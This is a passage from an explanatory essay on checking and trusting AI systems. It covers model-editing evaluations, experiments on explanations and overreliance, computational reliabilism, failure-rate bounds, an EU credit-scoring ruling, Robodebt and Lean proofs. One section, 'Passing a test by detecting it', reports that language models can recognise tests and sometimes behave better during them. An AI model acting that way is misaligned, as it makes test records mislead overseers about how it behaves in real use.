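Even the high scores for the edited fact itself were partly due to how researchers tested it. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that a Llama 2 model had answered wrongly, used six editing methods to teach it the right answers, and then asked the questions again in an ordinary way. The methods averaged 38.5%, compared with about 96% in the usual tests. Scores ranged from 61.1% for a form of fine-tuning and 58.5% for ROME down to 1.2% for GRACE, which stores its edits in an added module.

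Yang and colleagues looked for the cause by changing one feature of the usual test at a time, using 3,000 questions and a Llama 3 model. Each row below also includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Test | ROME | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 98.5% | 100% |
| Instructions come before the question | 93.0% | 93.7% |
| The model has to build on its own words | 85.1% | 80.0% |
| A second language model judges the whole answer | 78.3% | 75.1% |
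| The answer runs until the model stops | 55.6% | 52.8% |

In the third row, the test no longer uses teacher forcing, which gives the model part of the right answer, something real users can't do. For example, one question is whom the photographer Grete Stern married, and the answer is Horacio Coppola. With teacher forcing, the test supplies "Horacio" before it checks for "Coppola", even if the model would have begun with another name.

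The usual test also cut each answer to the length of the correct one, which hid anything the model wrote after that point. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, an edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. Some users might forgive repetition, but another answer began with the correct "April 1st" and then claimed that 1 April ends at noon on 2 April. Part of the last drop in the table may be due to the second model's strict grading of repetition, so the true figure for wrong answers could be somewhat lower.

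A firm that maintains a system will need to correct it more than once. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in a row, a third of the number of rules that XCON's staff changed in a year. Fine-tuning averaged 40.5% on the corrected questions and the other methods averaged 9.3%, with ROME getting almost none right. But fine-tuning preserved only 0.4% to 20.4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions, depending on the model. GRACE preserved all of them, but only about 2% of its corrections worked. In a smaller experiment with MEMIT, an extension of ROME for many edits, each new batch of 20 corrections damaged the earlier ones.

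*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) still uses teacher forcing to score whether an edit worked, so high published scores need checking. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) rejects teacher forcing because it can leak the answer, and tests models after 1, 10 and 100 edits. However, *More Edits, More Stable* (2026), which studies a technique called lifelong normalization, claims in its title that a long series of edits need not end in collapse. Yang and colleagues' results may therefore show the limits of six methods rather than of editing in general.

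### What counts as a belief in a language model?

Better editing methods would still need a definition of a correct edit. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve problems with model editing, several of which come from research on belief revision and also affect knowledge bases.

A new fact can be compatible with many possible worlds. For example, if someone learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian or both something else. Similarly, a report that Arden has left Ireland doesn't establish where Arden lives now. A knowledge base can remove the old address and leave the entry blank, but a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and nobody knows what the probability of "Sweden" or "France" should now be.

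Many consequences are also matters of degree. A reasoner that learns a new species is a vertebrate should adjust its estimate of how likely the species is to be venomous, but experts may disagree about how much. Without an agreed answer, researchers can't mark an edited model right or wrong.

A language model trained on text by millions of authors may reproduce different authors' views in different contexts. If so, an edit might change the answer in one context but not in another, because there was no single belief to change. Training a model to answer truthfully may make its views more consistent, but Hase and colleagues say nobody knows by how much.

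They also question why a few training steps that make one phrase more likely should make a model rationally revise everything connected to it. Models learn to predict text from a fixed collection, which does not require them to revise what they have learned when the world changes. Some evidence points the other way, since models sometimes learn more readily from sources that have proved informative.

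It is unclear where to look for a model's confidence. A model that is 80% sure of the title of Beyoncé's latest album could give that title a probability of 80%, or it could write the title every time, followed by "I am 80% sure". An edit that raises the probability might not change the written statement.

Because there were no agreed answers to check edits against, Hase and colleagues created artificial data for which they could calculate the right ones. The data consisted of sentences about people and places with known statistical links, such as one between where people study and what job they do. They trained a language model on the sentences and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. After each edit, the language model's probabilities consistently diverged from the Bayesian model's. A small model trained on artificial sentences may behave differently from a large commercial one, but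 vague questions or disputed answers can't explain the failure here.

Hase and colleagues also point out that almost all tests of editing, including ROME's, replace true answers with false ones. Earlier research found that inserting a falsehood is easier than correcting a model's mistake, so these tests may overstate how well the methods repair real errors.

### Finding the fault and checking the repair

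Someone who sees Arden's accounts in euros can follow the justification in a knowledge base to the Irish address and look up who entered it and when. The justification lists the entries that could be wrong, but a person may still need outside knowledge to tell whether the error is in the address or the tax rule. Causal tracing helps much less with a language model. It can identify the layers where the model retrieves the address, but not which training documents the address came from or whether other facts came from the same bad source.

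Learned systems have an advantage when nobody can state what is wrong. If a network keeps confusing two species of sparrow, a birdwatcher can retrain it on more labelled photographs without being able to describe the difference. Someone correcting a hand-written system has to put the error into words. A readable learned model has some of the advantages of both, since a doctor who recognised the asthma pattern could remove it by changing one term.

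The two kinds of system differ most in how easily someone can check that a correction broke nothing else. If the rules in a knowledge base have no exceptions, any conclusion whose justification doesn't include the old address still stands. A program can list the stored conclusions that the change affected for a person to read. For Arden, the list has six entries besides the payroll returns. If rules hold only by default, as most of Cyc's do, a new fact can also defeat a conclusion that it never supported, so the program has to recheck the arguments against each conclusion. Checking becomes much harder when rules affect one another in ways that nobody has recorded, as they did in XCON.

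Editing a language model produces no such list. ROME changes a table of about 10 million weights in GPT-2 XL, and every answer the model gives passes through that table. The only practical check is to ask the model the same questions before and after the edit and compare its answers. If 3,000 randomly chosen answers are all unchanged, a tester can be 95% confident that the edit altered fewer than one in a thousand answers of that kind.

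The test questions also have to be the right kind. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Local Edits* that standard tests cover too little of a model's knowledge. They made small, controlled changes to the model's internal representations to examine knowledge outside the test questions, and found that edits had effects there that the usual scores did not reflect. They also report that limiting this drift during an edit preserved more of the model's knowledge without making the edit less accurate. For ordinary testing, the most important questions are those about the facts most closely related to the edited one. One of the unrelated questions in Yang and colleagues' test set asks when a clock tower in London was built. A model could answer thousands of questions like that correctly even if the edit had also made it wrongly place Cedar in Sweden.

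## Do people rely on a system more wisely when they can see its reasoning?

Showing users how a system reached its answer might help them notice when the answer is wrong. It might also make them less likely to check for errors, because an answer that comes with reasons is more convincing even when it is wrong. Experiments with several thousand people have found both effects.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) defines appropriate reliance as accepting a system's advice when it is right and correcting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. Reliance is judged case by case, so a user who has good evidence that a system is usually right still overrelies on it when they accept one of its mistakes.

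People also trust each other in some situations but not others. In *Contextual Trust*, Kearns (2022) describes lending a car to a friend who had learned to drive in a quiet suburb. After the friend drove the wrong way down a one-way street in San Francisco, Kearns still trusted him with the car in the suburb but not in the city.

### 82 right decisions either way

Suppose a system advises a loan officer on whether to approve 100 applications, and 80 of its recommendations are right. These invented figures show how an explanation could make the officer accept more of the advice without making better decisions:

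| What the officer does | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the advice alone | 70 | 8 | 78 | 82 |
| Sees the advice and an explanation | 76 | 14 | 90 | 82 |
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| Relies perfectly | 80 | 0 | 80 | 100 |

With the explanation, the officer accepts 12 more recommendations. Six are right and six are wrong, so the gains and losses cancel out. If the lender measured only how often the officer took the advice, the explanation would look like a success.

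The result depends on how accurate the system is. If 95 of its 100 recommendations were right and the officer accepted the same proportions of right and wrong advice as before, the explanation would raise the number of right decisions from about 86 to 92. But the officer would get 95 right by accepting every recommendation.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that in earlier studies reporting benefits from explanations, the AI system was more accurate alone than when people used its help to decide. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the system's help, but the system alone was right 87% of the time. An explanation can improve results in such a study just by persuading people to stop overruling the system.

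### What physicians and auditors wanted

Shortliffe, who helped develop MYCIN, also studied what its intended users wanted. Teach and Shortliffe (1981) surveyed physicians for *An analysis of physician attitudes regarding computer-based clinical consultation systems*. The ability to explain came first in the list of six features that physicians rated most important for future advisory programs. That is a good reason to provide explanations, but it doesn't show that physicians would use them to catch mistakes.

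In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (1995), Ye and Johnson had twenty practising auditors evaluate conclusions from a simulated expert system. The system offered three kinds of explanation: traces of its steps, like MYCIN's; justifications for those steps; and descriptions of its overall strategy, like NEOMYCIN's.

Justifications did the most to change the auditors' attitudes. This supports Clancey's view that a list of rules leaves out something users need. But the experiment measured whether the auditors believed the system's conclusions, not whether they relied on it appropriately.

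A persuasive explanation may also have little to do with how the system works. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (Rosenfeld and Richardson, 2019) uses "justification" more loosely than Clancey did, for any argument that a decision is right, even one unrelated to how the system made the decision.

### When people and AI are equally accurate

Bansal and colleagues tested explanations on tasks where people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that blindly accepting the AI's advice would not be the best policy. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered reasoning questions from an American law school admission test. Each group had about 100 people.

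For each task, one group worked alone and another saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Other groups also saw explanations. For the reviews, these were words or phrases highlighted by either a post hoc attribution method or one of the researchers. For the law school questions, they were short arguments based on a test preparation book.

On the beer reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time and people working alone 82%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence level reached 89%. Those who also saw highlighted words supporting the recommendation reached 88%, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either, and the researcher's highlights worked no better than the automatic ones.

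The averages hid two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explanations that argued only for the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, the explanations helped people when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found most of the AI's mistakes about books obvious and so learned to rely on it less.

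They also tried giving people the case for a second answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People became less likely to accept the low-confidence recommendations, but their decisions didn't improve significantly. They still had to work out which of those recommendations were wrong, and they got no help with the mistakes the AI made confidently.

Language models explain most of their answers without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of these explanations on 308 American adults. Each person answered eight hard factual questions with the help of "Theta", a fictional language model whose responses the researchers prepared using ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both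 or neither.

The last column below is calculated on the assumption that people would accept the same shares of right and wrong answers from a more accurate model.

| Added to the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Right decisions (Theta right 50% of the time) | Right decisions (if Theta were right 90% of the time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
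| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. (Without explanations, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right, so the wrong answers tended to look plausible.) Sources alone led to the best decisions in the experiment, but with a model that was right 90% of the time, sources plus an explanation would do better, and accepting every answer would do better still. A company therefore needs to know how accurate its system is, and how accurate its users are without it, to decide how to present the system's answers.

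### One bedroom and three bathrooms

Seeing how a model works can also distract people from the case they are judging. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum, like the threshold unit in the lending example. People saw a version with either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and were shown either the weights as well or only the predictions. The two versions gave the same rounded predictions for almost every apartment, so any difference in people's behaviour came from what they saw of the model.

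In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict, but they did not use it any better. Their own estimates were no closer to the model's predictions than those of people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, even though both groups would have done better on average on ordinary apartments by adopting the predictions.

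The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. So Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues made up an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model overpriced. People who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to those in the rest of the country, found the same result.

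In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model and then had a chance to change their estimates. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model's prediction:

```
weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|
```

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. The average weight of advice was about the same for the two-feature model with visible weights as for the eight-feature black box. Labelling the black box "Model" or "Human Expert" also made no significant difference. This time, people who saw the weights were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes.

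Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had given people too much to look at, and that they overlooked the strange number of bathrooms as a result. They tested this on another 800 people by warning some of them that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights again did worse than people who saw a black box when there was no warning, but about as well when there was one. This fits the explanation, though the experiments covered only one kind of model and one task, and the participants weren't property experts.

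In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out the predictions of models that researchers usually consider interpretable, and to say how a prediction would change if the input changed. People made more mistakes as the number of operations grew. Similarly, in the first two apartment experiments, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at guessing the model's predictions.

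Readable models are still useful for finding faults. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could design the three-bathroom apartment because they had read the model's weights and seen where it would fail, which would have been harder with a black box. But reading the model got in the way of people who were trying to price an apartment. A lender might therefore have an auditor study the model beforehand and show loan officers a warning about unusual applicants instead of the formula.

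### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos and colleagues think people overrely on AI partly because checking an explanation often takes as much work as doing the task themselves. Someone who has to read a whole passage to check an AI's answer about it might as well answer the question without the AI. If checking were much easier than the task, more people would check.

One experiment tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its supposed route highlighted on the maze. When the recommendation was wrong, the route went through a wall, so these participants could find the mistake by following the route.

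With 340 people in the first experiment, the highlighted route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. It reduced overreliance in the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, where finding the way out alone took far more effort than following a line. Vasconcelos and colleagues then varied how easy the explanation was to use:

- Some people got the route as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right". They overrelied more than people who saw the highlighted route, and about as much as people with no explanation.
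- For others, the line turned blue where it crossed a wall. None of them accepted a wrong answer, though there were only 15 people in this group.

In an experiment with 114 people, overreliance was also lower when each correct maze earned a bonus of 50 cents rather than one cent. If the AI is wrong on a fifth of mazes, catching all its mistakes is worth an average of 10 cents a maze at the higher rate but a fifth of a cent at the lower one, and few people would search a large maze for so little.

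This is the best evidence that explanations can help, but mazes are an unusually favourable case. The route is a complete argument for the exit, and the user can see every wall. A derivation from a knowledge base is also a complete argument, but its premises are about the world outside. If the knowledge base has Arden's old address, the derivation of its tax bill is like a route drawn on an old map that is missing a new wall. Length is also a problem, as Cyc's 16-page chemistry explanations were probably more like the written directions than the highlighted line.

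Sources let users check a language model's answers. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources helped people rely on the model more appropriately, making them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so the sources may not explain the whole difference. The links were also real and mostly accurate, and invented or irrelevant ones could make a wrong answer look better supported.

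Some explanations contained evidence against their own answers. One of Theta's wrong answers was that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, a share of about half. People accepted 83.3% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it contradicted itself, even though checking required no more than reading a paragraph. The contradictions occurred in only three questions, so some of the difference may be due to the questions themselves.

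### Form and presentation

None of these experiments compares an explicit system directly with a learned one. The auditors' expert system and the maze-solving AI were simulations, and Theta's answers were prepared in advance. The apartment experiments compared different displays of one kind of model. In each case, people reacted to what was on the screen, regardless of the form of knowledge behind it.

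People also usually can't tell from the screen whether an explanation is faithful. Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT and asked them about its explanations. Nine thought the explanations at least partly described how ChatGPT had reached its answers. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected this.

A fair comparison would need an explicit system and a learned one that did the same task with equal accuracy. Their mistakes would also have to be equally noticeable, or users might catch more of one system's errors just because they were more obvious. Some users would see only the answers, some would also see explanations known to be faithful, and others would see explanations written to persuade. Researchers would then count right decisions, as in the loan officer's table. Finding a faithful explanation of a large language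 model's answer would be the hardest part.

The form of the knowledge could still affect what a user learns from checking. For example, a loan officer might check a refusal attributed to the applicant's debts and find that the applicant has none. A knowledge base's refusal would then rest on a false premise, but a language model may have refused for a reason other than the one it gave.

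## Can a record of reliability justify trust on its own?

If explanations often don't help users spot mistakes, a lender might ignore the explanations and just measure how often its system is right. Some philosophers think a good enough record justifies believing a system's answers even if nobody understands how it reaches them, and medicine has long relied on track records in the same way.

### Treatments that nobody could explain

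For nearly a century, doctors prescribed aspirin for pain without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for more than fifty years, even though its mechanism is still uncertain. They had good reason to use both drugs because patients got better.

Doctors have made mistakes by relying on plausible explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because the people taking them were getting cancer and dying more often than the comparison group.

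Defenders of opaque medical AI conclude that careful testing matters more than explaining how a system works. They would approve a system for a specific task, much as regulators approve a drug for a specific condition, then compare it with current practice on real patients and keep checking it. On this view, the pneumonia model with the asthma pattern was fine for predicting deaths, but hospitals shouldn't use it to decide whom to send home unless someone has tested it for that.

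If the opaque system is more accurate, choosing a readable one could lead to deaths. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, which defends readable systems, quotes the charge that preferring them may be a "lethal prejudice". Rudin would reply that readable models are often just as accurate. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* points out that clinicians may prefer a readable system even when it is less accurate.

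A preference for readable systems could matter in practice. Suppose doctors alone are right in 80% of cases, an opaque system in 92% and a readable one in 88%. If doctors always follow the readable system but follow the opaque one in only a third of cases, chosen at random, they will be right 88% of the time with the readable system and 84% with the opaque one. The hospital might do better still by persuading them to follow the opaque system.

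The comparison with drugs also has a weakness, because aspirin is the same substance every year but a developer may replace an AI model within months. The record then has to start again for the new model, unless someone can show that the old results still apply.

### Computational reliabilism

*Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) presents a more exact form of the argument from reliability, called computational reliabilism. It adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compared such a process to a good espresso machine. A reliable machine that makes a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine may just be luck.

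Durán and Formanek were writing about computer simulations, which can involve far too many steps for a person to check. They argue that a scientist can still be justified in believing the results if the simulation is a reliable process. Evidence that it is reliable can come from four sources:

| Source | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Checking that the program solves its equations correctly, and that its results match measurements |
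| Robustness analysis | Checking whether models built in different ways give the same result |
| History | Looking at where similar methods have succeeded and failed |
| Expert knowledge | Asking specialists to judge the methods and results |

They consider expert knowledge a rather weak source by itself, because experts can be idiosyncratic.

Goldman's theory requires a process to be reliable, but doesn't require people to know that it is. Durán and Formanek add that a scientist who relies on a method of verification should be able to give reasons for thinking the method is reliable. Those reasons may need support too, and they admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends. Clancey had the same problem when he tried to justify MYCIN's rules.

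*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) extends the theory to medicine. In its example, a system calculates chemotherapy doses. Hospital staff are justified in believing a dose is correct if the system reliably calculates correct doses, even though they can't follow the calculation. Durán and Jongsma doubt that a second algorithm can solve the problem by explaining the first, because people would then have to trust the second. This objection doesn't apply to a model that people can read directly.

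However, they don't think a reliable result is enough to justify acting on it. Suppose a system accurately predicts that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately to be safe. Others would wait for symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects. Doctors can't tell from the prediction alone which risk is worse.

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, find that computational reliabilism doesn't specify how reliable a process has to be. Producing more true beliefs than false ones is only a minimum, which a system that is right 51% of the time would meet. They argue that the threshold should depend on how serious the consequences of a mistake would be.

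Second, it leaves out the user. Schmidt and Blatt describe a rescue robot whose screen labels an object "door, 100%". A novice may conclude that the object is certainly a door, while someone who knows the robot's limits will be more cautious. The same output can therefore lead to reliable beliefs in one person and unreliable ones in another. Most users can't investigate the system themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt think users will usually have to depend on institutions that certify it.

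### Do people meet the standard?

People often can't explain their decisions accurately. Recruiters reject candidates and doctors make diagnoses without describing how they decided, and any reasons they give may be rationalisations. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) therefore worry that critics overestimate how transparent people are and so hold AI to an unrealistically high standard.

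In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill breaks the argument into two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that these systems should be more transparent.

The second premise is doubtful even if the first is true. If a lender's staff refuse applicants for reasons nobody can discover, replacing them with an equally opaque system doesn't solve the problem and could make it worse, because a faulty model may affect every applicant at every branch, while a prejudiced loan officer affects only some. Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* also defends higher standards for algorithms in two kinds of situation.

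It can also be reasonable to ask more of a machine than of a person, because we can test a machine in ways we can't test a person. An investigator can rerun a loan model with only the applicant's address changed, but a loan officer who has already seen the application can't judge it afresh.

The double-standard argument works better against anyone who rejects every opaque system on principle. A system's opacity is a poor reason to prefer a person who is just as hard to question and makes more mistakes.

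### When explanations run out of time

Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, argue that an explanation can fail even if the explainer and the listener are honest, rational and eager to understand each other. They treat explaining as a search in which the explainer has to find a concept the listener already knows and connect it to the new one. The two may run out of time before they find such a concept, even if they share suitable knowledge.

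In the simplest version of their model, the explainer can try any of n concepts, of which the listener knows k. The average number of attempts before the explainer finds a shared one is

```
(n + 1) / (k + 1)
```

If the explainer has 100 concepts to try and the listener knows 10 of them, finding one the listener knows takes about 9 attempts on average. If the listener knows only one, it takes about 50.

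Neither person knows k at the start, and each failure lowers their estimate of it. Suppose they think it equally likely that they share 10 of the 100 concepts or none. After 20 failed attempts, the chance that they share any falls from 50% to about 9%. Giving up may then be sensible, although about one in eleven pairs in this position would have succeeded by continuing.

The explainer in this model searches almost blindly. A real explainer could ask what the listener knows, and a single answer might save dozens of attempts. The model also describes explaining something to one person in a limited time. A doctor with ten minutes may have to accept a system's answer without understanding it, but an auditor might have months to study it.

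Truong and colleagues regard trust as a weaker alternative to understanding. Someone who accepts an answer without understanding it can't easily adapt it to a new situation or explain it to anyone else. They also warn that language models can produce convincing but spurious explanations, which may lead people to stop asking for real ones.

### How much does a clean record prove?

Suppose the chemotherapy system has calculated doses for 3,000 patients without giving anyone a fatal one. If its true rate of fatal errors is p, the chance of a clean record in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually look for the highest p that would still give a clean record 5% of the time:

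```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,  so  p ≈ 3/n
```

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. This value of p is called the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 100 | About 3 in 100 |
| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 million | About 1 in a million |

After 3,000 trials without a fatal error, the system could still make one for one patient in 1,000. If hospitals used it for 100,000 patients a year, that rate would mean 100 deaths a year. The true number might be zero, but the trials can't establish that. A single failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the upper bound on the error rate to about 1.6 in 1,000.

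The trials also have to be independent. If testers write 30 questions and reword each one 100 times, they may learn little more from the resulting 3,000 questions than from the original 30. With 30 independent trials, the bound is about 10%.

An accurate record can also mislead if new cases differ from old ones. Suppose a lender's model is right for 95% of employees and 70% of self-employed people. If 90% of the test applicants are employees and the rest are self-employed, it will score 92.5%. If half of next year's applicants are self-employed, the same model's accuracy will fall to 82.5%. Durán and Jongsma note that the reliability of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that advised on cancer treatment, differed between a hospital in New York and one in Copenhagen.

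Explicit systems have this problem too, but people can sometimes find it in advance by reading the rules. For example, a test containing only employees would not show that a loan system treats self-employed people badly, but a loan officer could predict this from a rule that requires twelve monthly payslips.

### Passing a test by detecting it

In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could detect an emissions test and reduce pollution while it ran. The cars passed in the laboratory, but researchers measured much higher emissions on the road.

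Some language models can distinguish tests from ordinary use. In research published since 2025, leading models have often done this much better than chance, and developers have reported models writing in their chain of thought that they might be in a test. In some experiments, models behaved better when they appeared to treat the situation as a test. It is harder to establish how much this affects their behaviour in ordinary use, and a model may sound as if it suspects a test without acting any differently.

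The 3/n bound assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the system's future work. If a model behaves differently during tests, even 3 million trials without a failure show only how it behaves during tests, and running more tests of the same kind wouldn't help. Testers can make their cases more realistic, for instance by reusing requests from real customers. Developers can monitor the model after release and look inside it for signs that it represents the situation as a test.

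### A phone contract for €10 a month

A system that gets 99% of decisions right will still make 1,000 mistakes in 100,000 applications. Each person it wrongly refuses needs a way to challenge the decision, which requires information about their own case that the system's record doesn't provide.

This was the issue in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because, according to an automated credit assessment, she couldn't afford it. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, told her it had given "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data. It also gave her a score that implied very good credit, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

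The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided this information, but Vienna's city council declined to enforce the ruling, so CK went back to court. An expert appointed by the second court said that CK should receive, among other things, her data, the formula and the value the agency had assigned to each factor. The expert also wanted CK to see a year of scores from the same formula so that she could check whether the information was accurate.

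The Court of Justice ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to help her understand the decision well enough to contest it. Dun & Bradstreet couldn't have met this requirement just by handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible.

For example, an applicant with a job and a debt could receive all of the lending network's formulas, including `score = 0.4·h1 + 2.8·h2 − 1`, and have no idea what to dispute. Hearing "We would have approved you if you had no debt" would help her much more. If she actually has no debt, she can prove that the lender made a mistake. The Court suggested that, for credit profiles like CK's, it might be sufficient to tell people how much different data would have changed the result.

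A lender can find this out about any model by changing the data and running it again, so the ruling doesn't require every model to be readable. But the explanation has to describe what the company actually did with the data, so a plausible story invented afterwards would not be enough. The Court added that a system's complexity doesn't excuse a company from this duty. A lender that uses a large language model to decide applications may therefore struggle to comply, since nobody can yet reliably establish why such a model gave a particular answer.

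Companies also can't automatically refuse to disclose information on the grounds that it is a trade secret. They have to give the disputed material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. This allows someone with more expertise to examine a formula that would mean little to the applicant.

### Robodebt

A rule can be easy to read and still be unlawful. Between 2015 and 2019, an Australian government scheme known as Robodebt demanded money from people who had supposedly received too much in welfare benefits. It relied heavily on one calculation:

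```
assumed income per fortnight = yearly income from tax records / 26
```

If this average was higher than the income a person had reported while receiving benefits, the government asked them to explain the difference. If they couldn't, it could use the average to claim a debt.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and correctly reported no income for the other half. Their yearly income was A$26,000, so the formula assumed they had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when they had no work. They could then receive a demand to repay benefits they had been entitled to. The law based those benefits on what people earned in each fortnight, so a yearly average couldn't prove that they owed anything.

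Critics had publicly identified this mistake by early 2017. Members of a review tribunal began to rule against individual debts that year, but the government didn't appeal and their decisions weren't published, so the scheme continued. A royal commission later found that government lawyers had raised doubts about its legality as early as 2014. The scheme collapsed in November 2019, when the government conceded a case brought by Deanna Amato and the Federal Court declared her debt invalid. The next year, the government announced it would refund more than A$700 million.

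Many people who received demands had to find payslips that were several years old, and some paid because they couldn't find them. Winning a case before the tribunal cancelled one person's debt but left the formula in use for everyone else.

Robodebt also shows why telling people how different data would have changed a result may not be enough. The government could truthfully have told someone that they would have owed nothing if their yearly income had been lower. But to discover that the debt was unlawful, they needed to know that the government had divided that income by 26.

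## What becomes checkable when learned models are joined to explicit knowledge?

Anyone who saw that Robodebt divided a year's income by 26 could work out what was wrong with it. A language model contains no comparable line of code, but engineers can make it produce output that people or programs can check, such as a proof, a logical formula or a link to a document. A neurosymbolic system joins learned neural components to explicit knowledge or formal reasoning. Lenat and Marcus recommended this kind of hybrid after four decades of Cyc.

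*Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 132 methods for extracting readable rules from learned models and 117 for building written knowledge into them. Extracted rules often only approximate the model they came from, so they can have the same weakness as the second models that Rudin criticised. In the arrangements in this table, explicit knowledge helps produce or check the answer.

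| Arrangement | What people can check | What stays opaque |
|---|---|---|
| A model writes a proof and a program checks it | Whether the proof establishes the formal statement | How the model found the proof |
| A model translates a question into logic for a solver | The translation and the solver's reasoning | Why the model translated it that way |
| A model answers from documents or a knowledge graph | Whether the source supports the answer | Usually, whether the source produced the answer |
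| A network detects concepts and rules reason about them | The rules and how they were applied | What the network's concepts respond to |

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a form that a computer can check step by step. The lender's policy makes a very small example:

```
theorem approve_maria
    (rule : ∀ x, Employed x → ¬ InDebt x → Approve x)
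    (h1 : Employed maria)
    (h2 : ¬ InDebt maria) :
    Approve maria :=
  rule maria h1 h2
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement that if the lender's rule holds, Maria has a job and Maria is not in debt, then the lender should approve her. The last line is the proof, which applies the rule to Maria and supplies the two facts it requires. Lean's kernel, a fairly small program, does the final check that the proof establishes the statement. Without `h2`, the last line would prove only that the lender should approve Maria *if* she isn't in debt, so Lean would reject it.

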